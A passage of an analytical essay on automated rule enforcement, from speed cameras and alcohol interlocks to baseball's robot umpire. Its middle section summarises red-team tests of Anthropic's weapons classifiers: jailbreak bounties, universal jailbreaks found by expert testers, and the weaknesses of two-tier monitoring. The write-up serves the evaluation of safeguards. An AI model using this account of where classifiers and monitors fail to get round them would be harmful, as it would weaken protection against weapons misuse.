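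The last assumption is especially doubtful. Sotos points out that unless defenders can vaccinate people beforehand, they have to detect an attack, identify the agent, and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the infection takes hold. An attacker needs only one release. Defenders may face a long series of possible attacks, each needing its own defence. Broad protection, such as cleaner indoor air, would help most because it does not depend on knowing which pathogen is coming.

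Bostrom prefers differential technological development, in which researchers and funders prioritize protective technologies and delay dangerous ones. For example, they might support work on outbreak monitoring instead of cheaper ways to enrich uranium. He does not rely on this alone, because some weapons may stay easier to make than to defend against.

Nielsen asks how a liberal society could make this selective approach profitable. Safety is partly a public good, so markets supply too little of it. The classic remedy is to tax technologies that harm other people, and Nielsen wonders about an "AI danger tax" similar to a carbon tax. Charging AI companies beforehand makes sense because none could pay for a pandemic afterwards. But the rate would be hard to set, because the tax would apply to a disaster that may never happen, whereas a carbon tax applies to measurable emissions.

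Ćirković wants to go further and have researchers look inside the urn. They would map possible technologies and the links between them, like the "tech tree" in a computer game, so that governments could identify the black balls and avoid them. Ćirković compares this to the way a car mechanic can find a fault without knowing every part, by understanding how the main groups of parts work together. The analogy is limited because researchers have no record of failed civilisations comparable to a mechanic's experience with thousands of broken-down cars.

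A good map would also help attackers. Nielsen tells how Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. Taylor gave only a few hints, but another physicist read the interview and worked out a design. A map might therefore help most if it showed funders which broad fields need more defensive work without naming the most dangerous routes.

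### Could surveillance protect liberty?

Nielsen does not rule out surveillance. He dislikes Bostrom's panopticon, which would save the world but leave people living under Big Brother, and he asks whether someone could design a system that suppressed catastrophic risks and left people at least as free as they are today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", with mathematical guarantees where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He does not offer a design, but he thinks designers could remove many of the worst abuses fairly easily, because most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight and seldom divide the work among bodies with different motives.

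His main reason for hope is that Apple has far more information about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about the typical citizen, yet seems to have done individuals little harm. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Apple cannot arrest anyone, while a system for stopping attacks must eventually involve someone who can. The example suggests that the power to watch should be kept separate from the power to punish.

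An AI company keeps the two separate when it refuses a dangerous request, but combines them when it reports a user to the police. This is one more reason to require stronger evidence for a report than for a refusal.

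## Experiments and tests of how accurately machines apply a rule

Before a provider can refuse a question or report a user, its software has to decide whether a rule applies. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit, and the programs gave widely different results for the same drive. A speed limit should be among the easiest rules to automate, because the software only has to compare two numbers.

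### Fifty-two programs for one commute

The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They used speeds that a Toyota Prius's on-board computer had recorded during a real commute of about an hour. The speed limits came from a realistic file that the experimenters had made by hand. The students had two weeks to write programs that counted violations and issued mock tickets. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on an Oxford University blog, adds that they worked without collaborating.

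The first group was told to enforce "the letter of the law". The second was told to follow the law's intent, which Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) explains as tolerating minor infractions. The third worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and the experimenters talked these students through it.

Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit, so a single commute could produce more than 500. Students who had followed the letter of the law found that their programs ticketed the driver far more often than a police officer would have.

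Programs that read a car's speed correctly can still differ in how many tickets they issue. Suppose a sensor records a car's speed once a second where the limit is 50 miles an hour. The car does 52 for twelve seconds, 49 for three seconds, then 51 for ten. A program that punishes every reading above the limit issues 22 tickets. If it treats each unbroken run of speeding as one offence, it issues two. If it also ignores dips of a few seconds, it issues one, and if it allows a tolerance of five miles an hour, as many officers do, it issues none.

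Legislators had never needed to choose between these counts, because an officer with a speed gun usually takes one reading and makes one stop. They also hadn't said whether speeding for longer makes the offence worse. Hartzog told Ars Technica that there is "law on the books and law on the street", and the programmers had received only the law on the books.

The strictest programs would also have ticketed a driver who was trying to obey the law, because the Prius went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit. Practical Ethics distinguishes an algorithm that gets the facts wrong from one that removes discretion worth keeping. These tickets would be examples of the second problem, since the car really was speeding.

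After the experiment, someone asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software. All said no except one, who would agree if she could write in a secret exemption for herself. Shay and her colleagues concluded that bias enters when someone writes the code, which then applies that bias to everyone without adding more. They wanted the legislature or the police to draft a specification and test the software rigorously, and they warned against leaving such decisions to outside contractors.

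The experiment is much weaker evidence of how well a modern AI system would apply a speed limit. The students had no legal training, worked on one commute, and had to settle every question before their programs ran, whereas a language model can read the statute and the court decisions and consider the circumstances of a new case. The variation in the number of tickets doesn't measure error either, because nobody had established how many tickets were correct. The experiment does show that a rule can contain an exact number and still leave most of the decision to whoever automates it.

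### Language models that turn law into code

Language models now write programs of this kind. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares nine formalisations of ten provisions of EU law, all written by language models. A formalisation translates a legal text into logical rules, and a program can search for cases where two formalisations give different results. Some of the differences it found matched real controversies among legal commentators. Others could not have been predicted from the structure of the rules, because formalisations with similar structures did not reliably give the same results.

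*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites a study in which even legally trained people who coded Australia's Copyright Act reached different results unless they had first agreed on key terms. Bae's own criticism is that researchers usually compare a legal program's answers with those of someone who has read the same law, so a program can score well by repeating that person's mistakes.

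Bae graded programs against 10,901 annual disclosures in which Korean listed companies stated whether they counted as small or medium enterprises. Bae's hand-written rule at first agreed with 83 to 86 per cent of the disclosures. Adding one transitional provision, which let some firms keep their old status until March 2018, raised agreement to between 89 and 90 per cent. The provision is in an addendum, so a programmer who automated only the main text would have missed it. Some of the remaining disagreements may be due to companies misstating their status.

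Bae thinks some legal tests cannot be turned into code. German hospitals that perform too few of certain operations may still qualify to continue, unless insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about them. In the years Bae examined, the share of such hospitals that qualified rose from 34 to 64 per cent. A program could count the operations, but it could not have worked out from the wording alone which doubts insurers would consider justified and substantial. OpenAI's test of a "credible" risk of harm requires a similar judgement.

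*Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that when language models reason about legal texts, they seldom mistake support for contradiction, and that most of their errors are about whether the text contains enough information to support a conclusion. A weapons classifier has the same difficulty with a short question about a virus, because questions to a chatbot often contain too little information for any judgement.

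Korean companies disclose their status every year, which provides a record to check a machine's answers against. Nobody has a similar record of thousands of past bioweapon attempts, so developers test their classifiers with staged attacks.

### Staged attacks on weapons classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of Anthropic's method of training classifiers from written rules, called a constitution. The rules allowed the model to explain high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. One classifier checked the user's request, and another checked the model's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway through.

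In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced testers, to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets a model to answer nearly every dangerous question in a field. Participants had to obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice who wants to build a weapon needs reliable, detailed help with many steps and cannot tell when an answer is wrong.

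Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the classifier, with a plausible range from about 3,200 to 7,400. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, or more than six at roughly full detail. One report looked like a complete success until Anthropic traced it to a flaw in the surrounding software, which suggests that testers should attack the whole system as well as the classifier.

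The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use, so Sharma and colleagues trained new classifiers on a constitution about chemical weapons. In automated tests on jailbreak attempts held out of the training data, the model refused 14 per cent without the classifiers and more than 95 per cent with them. The classifiers increased the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

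These are good results, but they come from two different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused too many harmless questions. The later version refused few harmless questions, but its 95 per cent figure comes from a test with automated attacks, which did not adapt to it as a determined person would.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported human attacks and refusals of ordinary questions for the same systems. The main change was to judge each answer together with the question that produced it. Screening in two stages also reduced computation. In the final system, a detector that needs very little computation reads the protected model's internal activity during every conversation. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether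 to refuse.

The testers had eight target questions this time. In the table, an attack counts as successful if it obtained more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Successful attacks | Attempts | Ordinary queries refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
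| One classifier reading question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| First two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system's refusal rate comes from a month of real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. Nearly all real queries are presumably harmless, so the figure is close to the false-positive rate. It is about a third lower than the 0.073 per cent refused by Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous generation. They compare it with the 0.38 per cent in the earlier paper, which makes the improvement look more than sevenfold. The two intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one.

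The reduction in computing is much more impressive. The new generation uses 3.5 per cent of the computing the previous one needed, so a provider can hardly cite expense as a reason for leaving conversations unchecked.

The evidence that the final system is harder to defeat is weaker than it looks, because testers recorded only one success. At the previous generation's success rate, they would have expected 3.7 successes in the final system's 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time by luck. At the two-stage version's rate, they would have expected 1.7, so the test cannot distinguish the final system from the two-stage version.

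No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. But expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the first two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. A well-funded attacker might resemble those experts more than the average bounty hunter.

Cunningham and colleagues write that OpenAI's safeguards also have two tiers. The first checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject such as biology. If it does, a classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempts to extract harmful content. A topic filter should be harder to get past by disguising one's purpose, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as biology students' homework questions, to the second tier. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute and its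 American counterpart, CAISI, for attacking versions of Anthropic's system, but they don't report the results of those attacks separately.

An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a few users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their low-compute detector flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. If 1 per cent of all queries concern biology and every refusal falls on one of them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05 per cent means that the system refuses 5 per cent of biology questions. A company that published only the overall rate would then understate the rate for biology questions a hundredfold.

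The share of attempts refused also differs from the share of attackers stopped. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But a weapons project needs many answers, and each blocked attempt gives the provider another chance to notice the account. A system that refuses 95 per cent of attempts might therefore stop almost every novice and still fail to stop someone who has found a universal jailbreak.

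### A million false flags

A machine can refuse a question because it is dangerous enough, without judging the person asking. Identifying dangerous people is much harder, even with a better classifier than any of these, because they are so rare.

Suppose a provider has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones. It flags 990 dangerous users and misses ten, but it also flags 999,999 innocent users, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

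In general, let D be the number of dangerous users and N the number of innocent ones. Let s be the share of dangerous users that the classifier catches, and f the share of innocent users that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is

sD / (sD + fN).

For half the flags to be correct, there must be 990 false flags to match the 990 correct ones. That is 990 out of 999,999,000 other users, a false-positive rate of just under one in a million and about a thousand times lower than the original 0.1 per cent. Raising the catch rate would make little difference, since catching every dangerous user would add only ten correct flags.

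| Innocent users wrongly flagged | Number of false flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 91% |

Only the last row reaches the certainty that Blackstone's ratio implies for a criminal conviction. The figures also depend on the invented number of attackers. With ten attackers instead of 1,000, the original classifier would produce about 100,000 false flags for each correct one.

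Chicago's parking tickets show how a high base rate of violations can make careless enforcement look more accurate. Henricks, Poulos and colleagues, in *475,106 Mistakes*, reviewed nearly 3.6 million tickets from 2012 to 2018 and found that 13.2 per cent penalised drivers when the restriction did not apply. That is a dismal record, but almost seven tickets in eight did not have that fault, because illegally parked cars are common. By contrast, nearly all of the imaginary classifier's flags are false, even though it wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand, because the people it is meant to catch are rare.

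A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose another classifier, just as accurate, examines everyone whom the first one flagged. It clears all but about 1,000 of the innocent users and keeps 980 of the dangerous ones, so roughly half the remaining flags are correct. It also wrongly clears ten attackers whom the first classifier had caught. In practice, two classifiers that learned from similar examples tend to make similar mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their detector of internal activity and a separate classifier erred more independently than two separate classifiers did, which is why combining them worked well. But this is still far from the complete independence that the calculation assumes.

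Refusals affect a larger share of users than of queries. Someone who sends 2,000 queries a year to a system that refuses 0.05 per cent of them at random has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one refusal. Real refusals cluster among people with particular interests, so the chance would be lower for most users and higher for virologists. Even so, a provider that treated one refused query as grounds for suspicion would soon suspect far more than one innocent user in a thousand. It would need a pattern of queries or evidence from outside the conversation to justify suspicion.

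### Refusals, closed accounts and police visits

A refused answer is the mildest consequence. If a million users were wrongly refused, most would lose a minute or two rephrasing the question or looking it up elsewhere. A few, such as a researcher in the middle of an outbreak, would lose much more. Software can refuse a request without any person reading the conversation, so a refusal need not expose anyone's private life.

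Closing a million accounts would be far more serious. People keep months of work in these accounts, and some depend on them for a living. They would also have to prove their innocence to a company that may not want to explain its suspicion in detail. A provider could have a person review every flag before closing an account. At ten minutes each, a million reviews would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for about 83 full-time reviewers. A large company could afford that. The greater harm would be to privacy, because the reviewers would read the conversations of a thousand innocent people for every dangerous one. They would also have to stay alert through weeks of false alarms.

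Small errors can do more harm when the system punishes people who fail to respond. The IRRPP, a research institute on race and public policy at the University of Illinois Chicago, found that the fine for a wrongful parking ticket could double, and that the city could then add 22 per cent in collection fees. The institute linked 2,313 of the wrongful tickets to bankruptcies, though a ticket may have been only one of several debts. Most of the escalating penalties fell on Black neighbourhoods. An AI provider could avoid a similar escalation by never treating a user's silence after a flag as an admission, and by letting restrictions lapse unless a reviewer renews them.

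Sending the police to a million innocent people would be indefensible. If two officers spent two hours on each visit, the visits would take four million hours of police time, or a year's work for about 2,000 officers. In a country with armed police, a few visits might end in a death.

Human review would reduce the proportion of innocent people among those flagged. Suppose reviewers cleared 99 per cent of the innocent users whom the classifier had flagged and kept 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. They would pass on about 10,000 innocent people and 891 dangerous ones, or about 11 innocent people for each dangerous one. Police could begin with checks that those people would barely notice, such as whether any had tried to buy restricted materials, and visit only those for whom they found further evidence. But the reviewers would also have cleared 99 of the dangerous users whom the classifier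 had caught, nearly ten times as many as it had missed.

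## Speed cameras, car interlocks and other automated enforcement in practice

Cities in Ontario, Canada, used cameras to enforce speed limits for nearly six years, until the provincial government banned them in November 2025. Because the cameras all stopped on the same day, their effect is fairly easy to see. A single act of speeding seldom kills anyone, so the case is of limited use for understanding how to prevent mass killing, but it shows how people respond when a machine enforces a rule that many of them break.

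### What happened when the cameras stopped

Toronto started with 50 cameras in January 2020 and had 150 by early 2025, most of them near schools. The cameras produced 628,165 speeding tickets in 2025 before they were banned, according to the journalist Matt Elliott, cited in *One more sign should do it…* (Marshall, 2026). The police team focused on road safety wrote about 14,500 that year.

A study by the Toronto children's hospital SickKids and Toronto Metropolitan University found that the cameras also cut the number of speeding vehicles in school zones by 45 per cent, as summarised in SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones*. The same study found an 87 per cent drop in vehicles going at least 20 km/h over the limit, according to the City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Update* (2025).

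After the ban, city staff set out to measure speeds for three days at each of 147 former camera sites. The City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026) compares the usable results they had by June 2026, from 104 sites, with speeds from when the cameras were running. The 85th-percentile speed, which 85 per cent of drivers do not exceed, rose by an average of 4.8 km/h. The share of vehicles going at least 11 km/h over the limit rose from 2.0 to 8.1 per cent. Speeds rose at 101 of the 104 sites, according to The Canadian Press' *Speeding spiked in Toronto after province pulled speed cameras* (2026).

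| Speed limit | Sites | Over the limit, with cameras | Over the limit, after removal | At least 16 km/h over, with cameras | At least 16 km/h over, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 | 37.5% | 71.1% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| 40 km/h | 53 | 19.2% | 38.6% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 50 km/h or more | 38 | 15.9% | 41.5% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| All | 104 | 20.4% | 43.8% | 0.6% | 2.9% |

One vehicle in five was over the limit even with the cameras on, so enforcement was never perfect. After the ban, the largest relative change was among the fastest drivers. The share of vehicles at least 16 km/h over the limit rose from 0.6 to 2.9 per cent, an increase of nearly 400 per cent. Toronto's mayor, Olivia Chow, spoke of a "four hundred per cent increase in speeds", according to Choghri (2026), in *Toronto streets 'significantly' more dangerous one year after speed camera ban*. Her wording confused the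 rise in the share of vehicles speeding by that much with a rise in speeds.

The city's comparison is good evidence that the cameras slowed traffic where they stood. Staff checked the two ways of measuring speed against each other at sites where both had run, and the overall difference was less than 1 km/h. The share of vehicles over the limit was 53 per cent lower with cameras than after their removal, close to the 45 per cent fall that the hospital's researchers had found when cameras were introduced. But the city had no comparison group of streets that never had cameras, so it cannot rule out that driving across Toronto got faster for some other reason. Staff thought the cameras had probably slowed drivers on other streets too, but they had no data on those streets.

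In Ottawa, compliance with the speed limit fell gradually after speed cameras were removed. *An update on speed cameras and school zone safety*, a post by Ottawa city councillor Gower, gives staff measurements from the city's eight original camera sites. While the cameras were running, 87 per cent of drivers kept to the limit. One week after the removal 62 per cent did, and after twelve weeks 41 per cent did. Thomas worried that constant threats weaken people's own reasons for obeying the law. In Ottawa, years of enforcement seem to have left most drivers with a habit that lasted only a few weeks. AI providers should expect the same of users whom a filter has merely discouraged from asking dangerous questions, since they may start again when it goes off.

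### Deaths and injuries

Toronto provides only thin evidence on whether removing speed cameras led to more fatal crashes. The City of Toronto counted 25 fatal collisions from December 2025 to May 2026, two of them within 100 metres of a former camera. In the same months of the previous four years, all with cameras, there were 25, 16, 21 and 17. Wilson (2026), in *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent*, compared the new figure with only the last three of those years, which made the rise look clearer than it was. If the true average had stayed at its earlier level of just under 20, chance alone would produce 25 or more about one time in seven.

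Annual totals are no more conclusive. Toronto had 39 road deaths in 2025, the fewest since its road safety plan began in 2016, according to CP24's *2025 saw the fewest road traffic deaths in Toronto* (2026). Choghri reports that the city had already reached 40 by mid-November 2026. But a record low is usually followed by a worse year even when nothing has changed. Serious injuries would be a better guide because they are more common. The City of Toronto (2026) estimated 255 serious-injury collisions for 2025, but complete records take about six months to arrive, so the June report did not include injuries.

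York Region, north of Toronto, reported larger improvements while its cameras were running. *Data shows Automated Speed Enforcement making a difference on Regional roads* reports 93 collisions by the end of the year, down from 175 annually, and 8 serious injuries, down from an average of 39. Some of that fall might have happened without the cameras. Toronto chooses its camera sites partly by their collision records, and if York does too, many of its sites will have had an unusually bad run just before the cameras arrived.

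The Cochrane review *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (2010) collected studies from several countries. All 28 studies that measured crashes found fewer near cameras, and in most the reduction was between 14 and 25 per cent. The reviewers thought the studies too varied and too weak to support a single estimate, but considered cameras worthwhile.

Preventing a fifth of crashes is a very good result for a road safety programme, but if the same share of pandemic attacks were prevented, the remaining four-fifths would still kill millions.

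### Revenue, late tickets and the Parkside Drive camera

Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, called the cameras a cash grab and dismissed the data in their favour as "a bunch of hogwash". The most notorious camera stood on Parkside Drive in Toronto, where the limit is 40 km/h. According to Choghri, it issued more than 70,000 tickets worth C$7.5 million, and vandals cut it down several times. *Speeding on this Toronto street up more than 500%* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a city speed sign a few metres away later recorded 3,675 vehicles doing 60 km/h or more in July 2026, up from 556 a year earlier.

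Some complaints were about how cities ran the cameras. Vaughan, another city north of Toronto, paused its programme after complaints about the "fairness" of the rollout, although AutoTrader.ca's *Why are we even discussing speed enforcement cameras* (2025) notes that the city had put up clear signs and given months of notice. Vaughan's ten cameras issued 30,000 tickets in three weeks, according to the Government of Ontario's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures*. That is about 140 per camera per day, roughly ten times Toronto's average in 2025. A city that fines so many people so quickly has probably put the cameras on roads that encourage speeding or set them to ticket drivers only slightly over the limit, and either choice will look like a trap.

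Late tickets were a related grievance. Ontario allowed 23 days to issue one, so someone who sped past the same camera every weekday could commit about sixteen offences before hearing of the first. In October 2025 Toronto decided that nobody would get a second ticket from the same camera until at least seven days after the first. It expected this to cost C$36,000 in software and C$495,000 a year in lost fines, a small price for removing one of the more reasonable objections. The city also planned bigger warning signs and a trial in which the cameras would work only from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays. It intended to have these changes in place by November 15, but Ontario's ban on speed cameras took effect on November 14.

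Toronto councillor Josh Matlow supported the cameras but thought secrecy had damaged public confidence in them. In *Making our Communities Safe by Supporting a Common Sense Approach*, he asked the city to adopt and publish a reasonable threshold, so that cameras would catch reckless drivers and spare people "trying their best to follow the law".

Other critics disliked the certainty of punishment itself. Rich's "sporting chance" objection would remain even if every ticket arrived the same day and the city gave the money to charity. The complaint about "living under constant surveillance" is another such objection, which insauga's *Speed cameras only issue tickets to drivers going 11 km/h above* (2025) connects with a Brampton petition that drew more than 8,000 signatures. The revenue complaint is harder to classify. Toronto used camera fines to pay for school crossing guards, which cost C$31.2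 million, so the city had a financial interest in continued speeding. A province could remove that interest by taking the fine revenue from cities, but many drivers who complain about a cash grab would probably still mind paying.

Despite these objections, most people in Ontario did not support banning the cameras. In the Angus Reid Institute's *Need for speed?* (2025), a survey of 853 adults shortly after the ban took effect, 49 per cent called it the wrong move and 38 per cent the right one. Among Ford's voters, 60 per cent approved. Men aged 55 and over were the most supportive age and gender group, at 54 per cent. The institute also mentions a Global News investigation which found that cameras had caught vehicles registered to Ford's cabinet ministers more than 20 times in three years.

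One supposed benefit of full enforcement is that it catches the powerful along with everyone else, which creates pressure to repeal bad laws. Ontario's government responded to that pressure by abolishing speed cameras and keeping the speed limits. Drivers who thought 40 km/h was too slow could again exceed it with less risk of a ticket, and nobody had to argue for raising the limit to 50.

Enforcement against catastrophic misuse would face less of this resentment in one respect. Nearly half of drivers at Toronto's former camera sites speed when there is no camera, but hardly anyone wants to make a pandemic weapon, so there is no large group of offenders to vote against the filters. AI companies also don't collect fines when they refuse questions. The people with a grievance would be lawful users such as virologists, who would complain about errors, secrecy and slow appeals. Toronto could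 have settled complaints of this kind cheaply if it had acted sooner.

### Slack by design

Automated systems often deliberately tolerate small violations. Brampton's mayor, Patrick Brown, said that the city's cameras had never ticketed anyone driving less than 11 km/h over the limit, which contradicted Ford's claim that drivers were getting tickets for going one or two km/h over. According to *Inside Baseball*, such margins exist elsewhere because the instruments are not exact and because the public would turn against cameras that were much stricter than police officers.

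Waterloo Region admitted that its speed cameras allow a margin above the limit but refused to say how large it is. In The Observer's *Region says there's leeway in speed cameras; few speeders fined* (2025), a spokesperson explained that if drivers knew the threshold, some would treat it as the real limit. This is a fair point, and it conflicts with Matlow's. A secret margin keeps more people near the posted limit, but drivers cannot know which rule the region is enforcing or check that it treats everyone alike. For speeding, openness seems worth letting some people drive a few kilometres an hour faster. The balance is different for weapons filters because a published boundary would help attackers, but independent auditors could examine the threshold without publishing it.

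Cities also leave slack in enforcement by warning drivers. Toronto put up signs at least 90 days before a camera started work and replaced them with permanent ones when it did. An officer reviewed the images before the city issued a penalty, which went to the vehicle's owner and did not affect anyone's driving record. blogTO (2022) reported that Toronto was also switching cameras off at random times of day because it lacked the staff to process all the tickets. Drivers slowed down anyway, since they could not tell when a camera was off.

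A filter that ran only some of the time would fail against a determined attacker, who could keep trying until it was off. A tolerance margin is useful for speeding because the harm grows gradually, and a driver doing 43 in a 40 zone is hardly more dangerous than one doing 40. But supplying a single missing detail can turn useless help with a pandemic weapon into decisive help. A cautious designer would therefore put the margin on the other side of the line and block some harmless questions close to it, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5.

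### The seat-belt interlock

Ontario's government also argued that cameras "do not stop speeding at the moment it occurs". It offered cities C$210 million for speed bumps, roundabouts, more police enforcement and other measures to "prevent speeding in the first place". Physical measures slow everyone, whatever their reason for hurrying, and Chow replied that fire engines and ambulances could not use main roads with speed bumps.

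Americans had rejected a much smaller imposition fifty years earlier. For cars built from August 1973, the US government let manufacturers choose between automatic protection, such as airbags, and an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Most chose the interlock, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could trigger it and keep the car from starting. Rich describes a public outcry that included charges of "Big Brotherism". In 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring the interlock or a seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

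From 1984, states began to fine people who did not wear a seat belt, and today about nine in ten Americans in front seats wear one. The public had rejected the seat-belt interlock, which made the offence impossible, but accepted a law that police enforced only now and then. The comparison is imperfect because the fines came a decade later, when attitudes to safety had changed. But the interlock also had two features that made a revolt likely. It interrupted every journey, even for people who were about to buckle up, and it mostly annoyed the same people it protected. A filter on weapons questions should be easier to defend, because it interrupts very few conversations and protects everyone else. An AI provider that checked every user's passport before every session would risk a revolt like the one against the interlock.

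### Cars that detect alcohol

Drunk driving is a better comparison, because it kills people other than the driver. More than 12,000 Americans a year die in crashes that involve a drunk driver. Rich uses drunk driving as the main test case for impossibility structures, and examines the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, which carmakers and the federal government were developing together. The device would measure alcohol from the driver's breath or skin, without the driver having to do anything special, and keep the car from moving if the reading was too high.

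Congress accepted the idea ten years later. In the 2021 infrastructure law, it directed regulators to require technology in new cars that passively detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving, with a final rule due by November 2024. The regulators asked for public comments in late 2023, then missed the deadline.

Accuracy is a large part of the difficulty. Suppose drivers start their cars 100 million times a day, and one time in 200 the driver is over the alcohol limit. A device that stops 95 per cent of drunk drivers and wrongly stops one sober driver in 10,000 would block 475,000 drunk drivers a day and about 10,000 sober ones, so about 98 per cent of the blocks would be correct. Nearly all the flags from a weapons classifier with the same error rates would be wrong, because attackers are much rarer than drunk drivers.

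Even an interlock that wrongly blocked only one sober start in 10,000 might be intolerable to drivers. A sober driver who starts the car 1,000 times a year would have about a one-in-ten chance of being wrongly blocked at least once that year. If the device erred once in 1,000 starts, the chance would be 63 per cent. Someone stranded outside a hospital at night would not care that most other blocks were correct. A chatbot's wrongful refusal is usually much less serious, so a provider can tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable in a car.

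Several other drawbacks on Rich's list also apply here. A driver who has had three glasses of wine may need to escape a wildfire or a violent partner, and someone could die if the car will not move. The device would create a record of how much people drink, which insurers and divorce lawyers would want to see. It could also fail to stop the worst offenders, who could keep an old car, since a rule for new cars takes decades to reach the whole fleet, or ask a sober friend to start the engine.

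The device would still be worthwhile despite such gaps. If it stopped only half of all drunk driving, it might save thousands of lives a year. It could begin with a high threshold, blocking only very drunk drivers, and become stricter as the sensors improved. Regulators could learn from its mistakes while it was already doing good. By contrast, the makers of a safeguard against pandemic weapons may not discover a failure until it is too late.

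### Limiters that the driver can override

European legislators chose a gentler device for speeding, intelligent speed assistance, which every new car sold in the European Union has had to include since July 2024. It uses road signs and digital maps to determine the speed limit. If the driver goes too fast, it sounds a warning, pushes back against the driver's foot or reduces the engine's power, depending on the model. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch it off until the next journey.

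The override lets a driver exceed the device's limit when a passenger is dying or the map shows the wrong limit. It also lets a driver deliberately do 100 past a school, so the device prevents only careless speeding. For a common offence, this trade-off is attractive because much speeding is careless and the police can concentrate on the rest.

The EU is stricter with heavy lorries, which must carry a limiter that holds them to 90 km/h and that the driver may not override. Lorries do more damage in a crash, and their drivers are professionals who accept many rules that would irritate a private motorist. Legislators might likewise find it easiest to impose firm controls on AI by starting with the tools and users that could do the most harm.

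No sensible provider would let users override a filter on weapons questions by asking more insistently, but a provider could lift the filter for a vaccine laboratory after checking who works there and what they are doing, as Anthropic did for the cyberdefenders it gave fuller access to Mythos 5. Such checks take longer than pressing a pedal, so providers would have to approve laboratories before an emergency.

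### Baseball's robot umpire

Speed limiters and speed cameras enforce a written limit. Major League Baseball also had a written rule for calling strikes, but it decided to automate a different one. A pitch that the batter does not swing at counts as a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an invisible box over home plate. *Inside Baseball* describes how the league spent seven years, starting in 2019, working out how to use cameras to make this call. The study draws on interviews with seven league executives and eleven fans, and on observation of the system during spring training.

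The rulebook's zone is a three-dimensional space whose top and bottom depend on how the batter stands. The automated zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, with its top at 53.5 per cent of the batter's standing height and its bottom at 27 per cent. The league dropped the batter's stance mainly because the cameras could not measure it reliably. It chose the percentages after testing how different zones affected play, because fans wanted more balls hit and fewer strikeouts.

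The league chose a flat plane because of how umpires called steep curveballs. Such a pitch can clip the front or back of the rulebook's box and land in the dirt. Under the rulebook it is a strike, but umpires had nearly always called it a ball. When the league tested a machine that followed the rulebook, players found its zone strange and complained about the curveballs. Umpires said that nobody would believe them if they called such pitches strikes. So the league moved the plane until the machine's calls matched the umpires' usual ones. The students at West Point who automated a speed limit had two weeks to deal with the same gap between the written rule and the usual practice.

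The league also limited how often it used the machine to decide calls. In the 2026 season human umpires called every pitch, and a team could appeal to the cameras until it had lost two challenges in a game. In a 2024 trial in the minor leagues, teams challenged about 1 per cent of pitches. A league survey that year found that 54 per cent of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38 per cent preferred human umpires alone, and 8 per cent preferred full automation. Fans also liked challenges best, though 23 per cent of them preferred full automation. One reason is that people in baseball value some of the slack in human umpiring for its own sake. Catchers, for example, are prized for their skill at moving the glove so that a doubtful pitch looks like a strike, and full automation would make that skill worthless.

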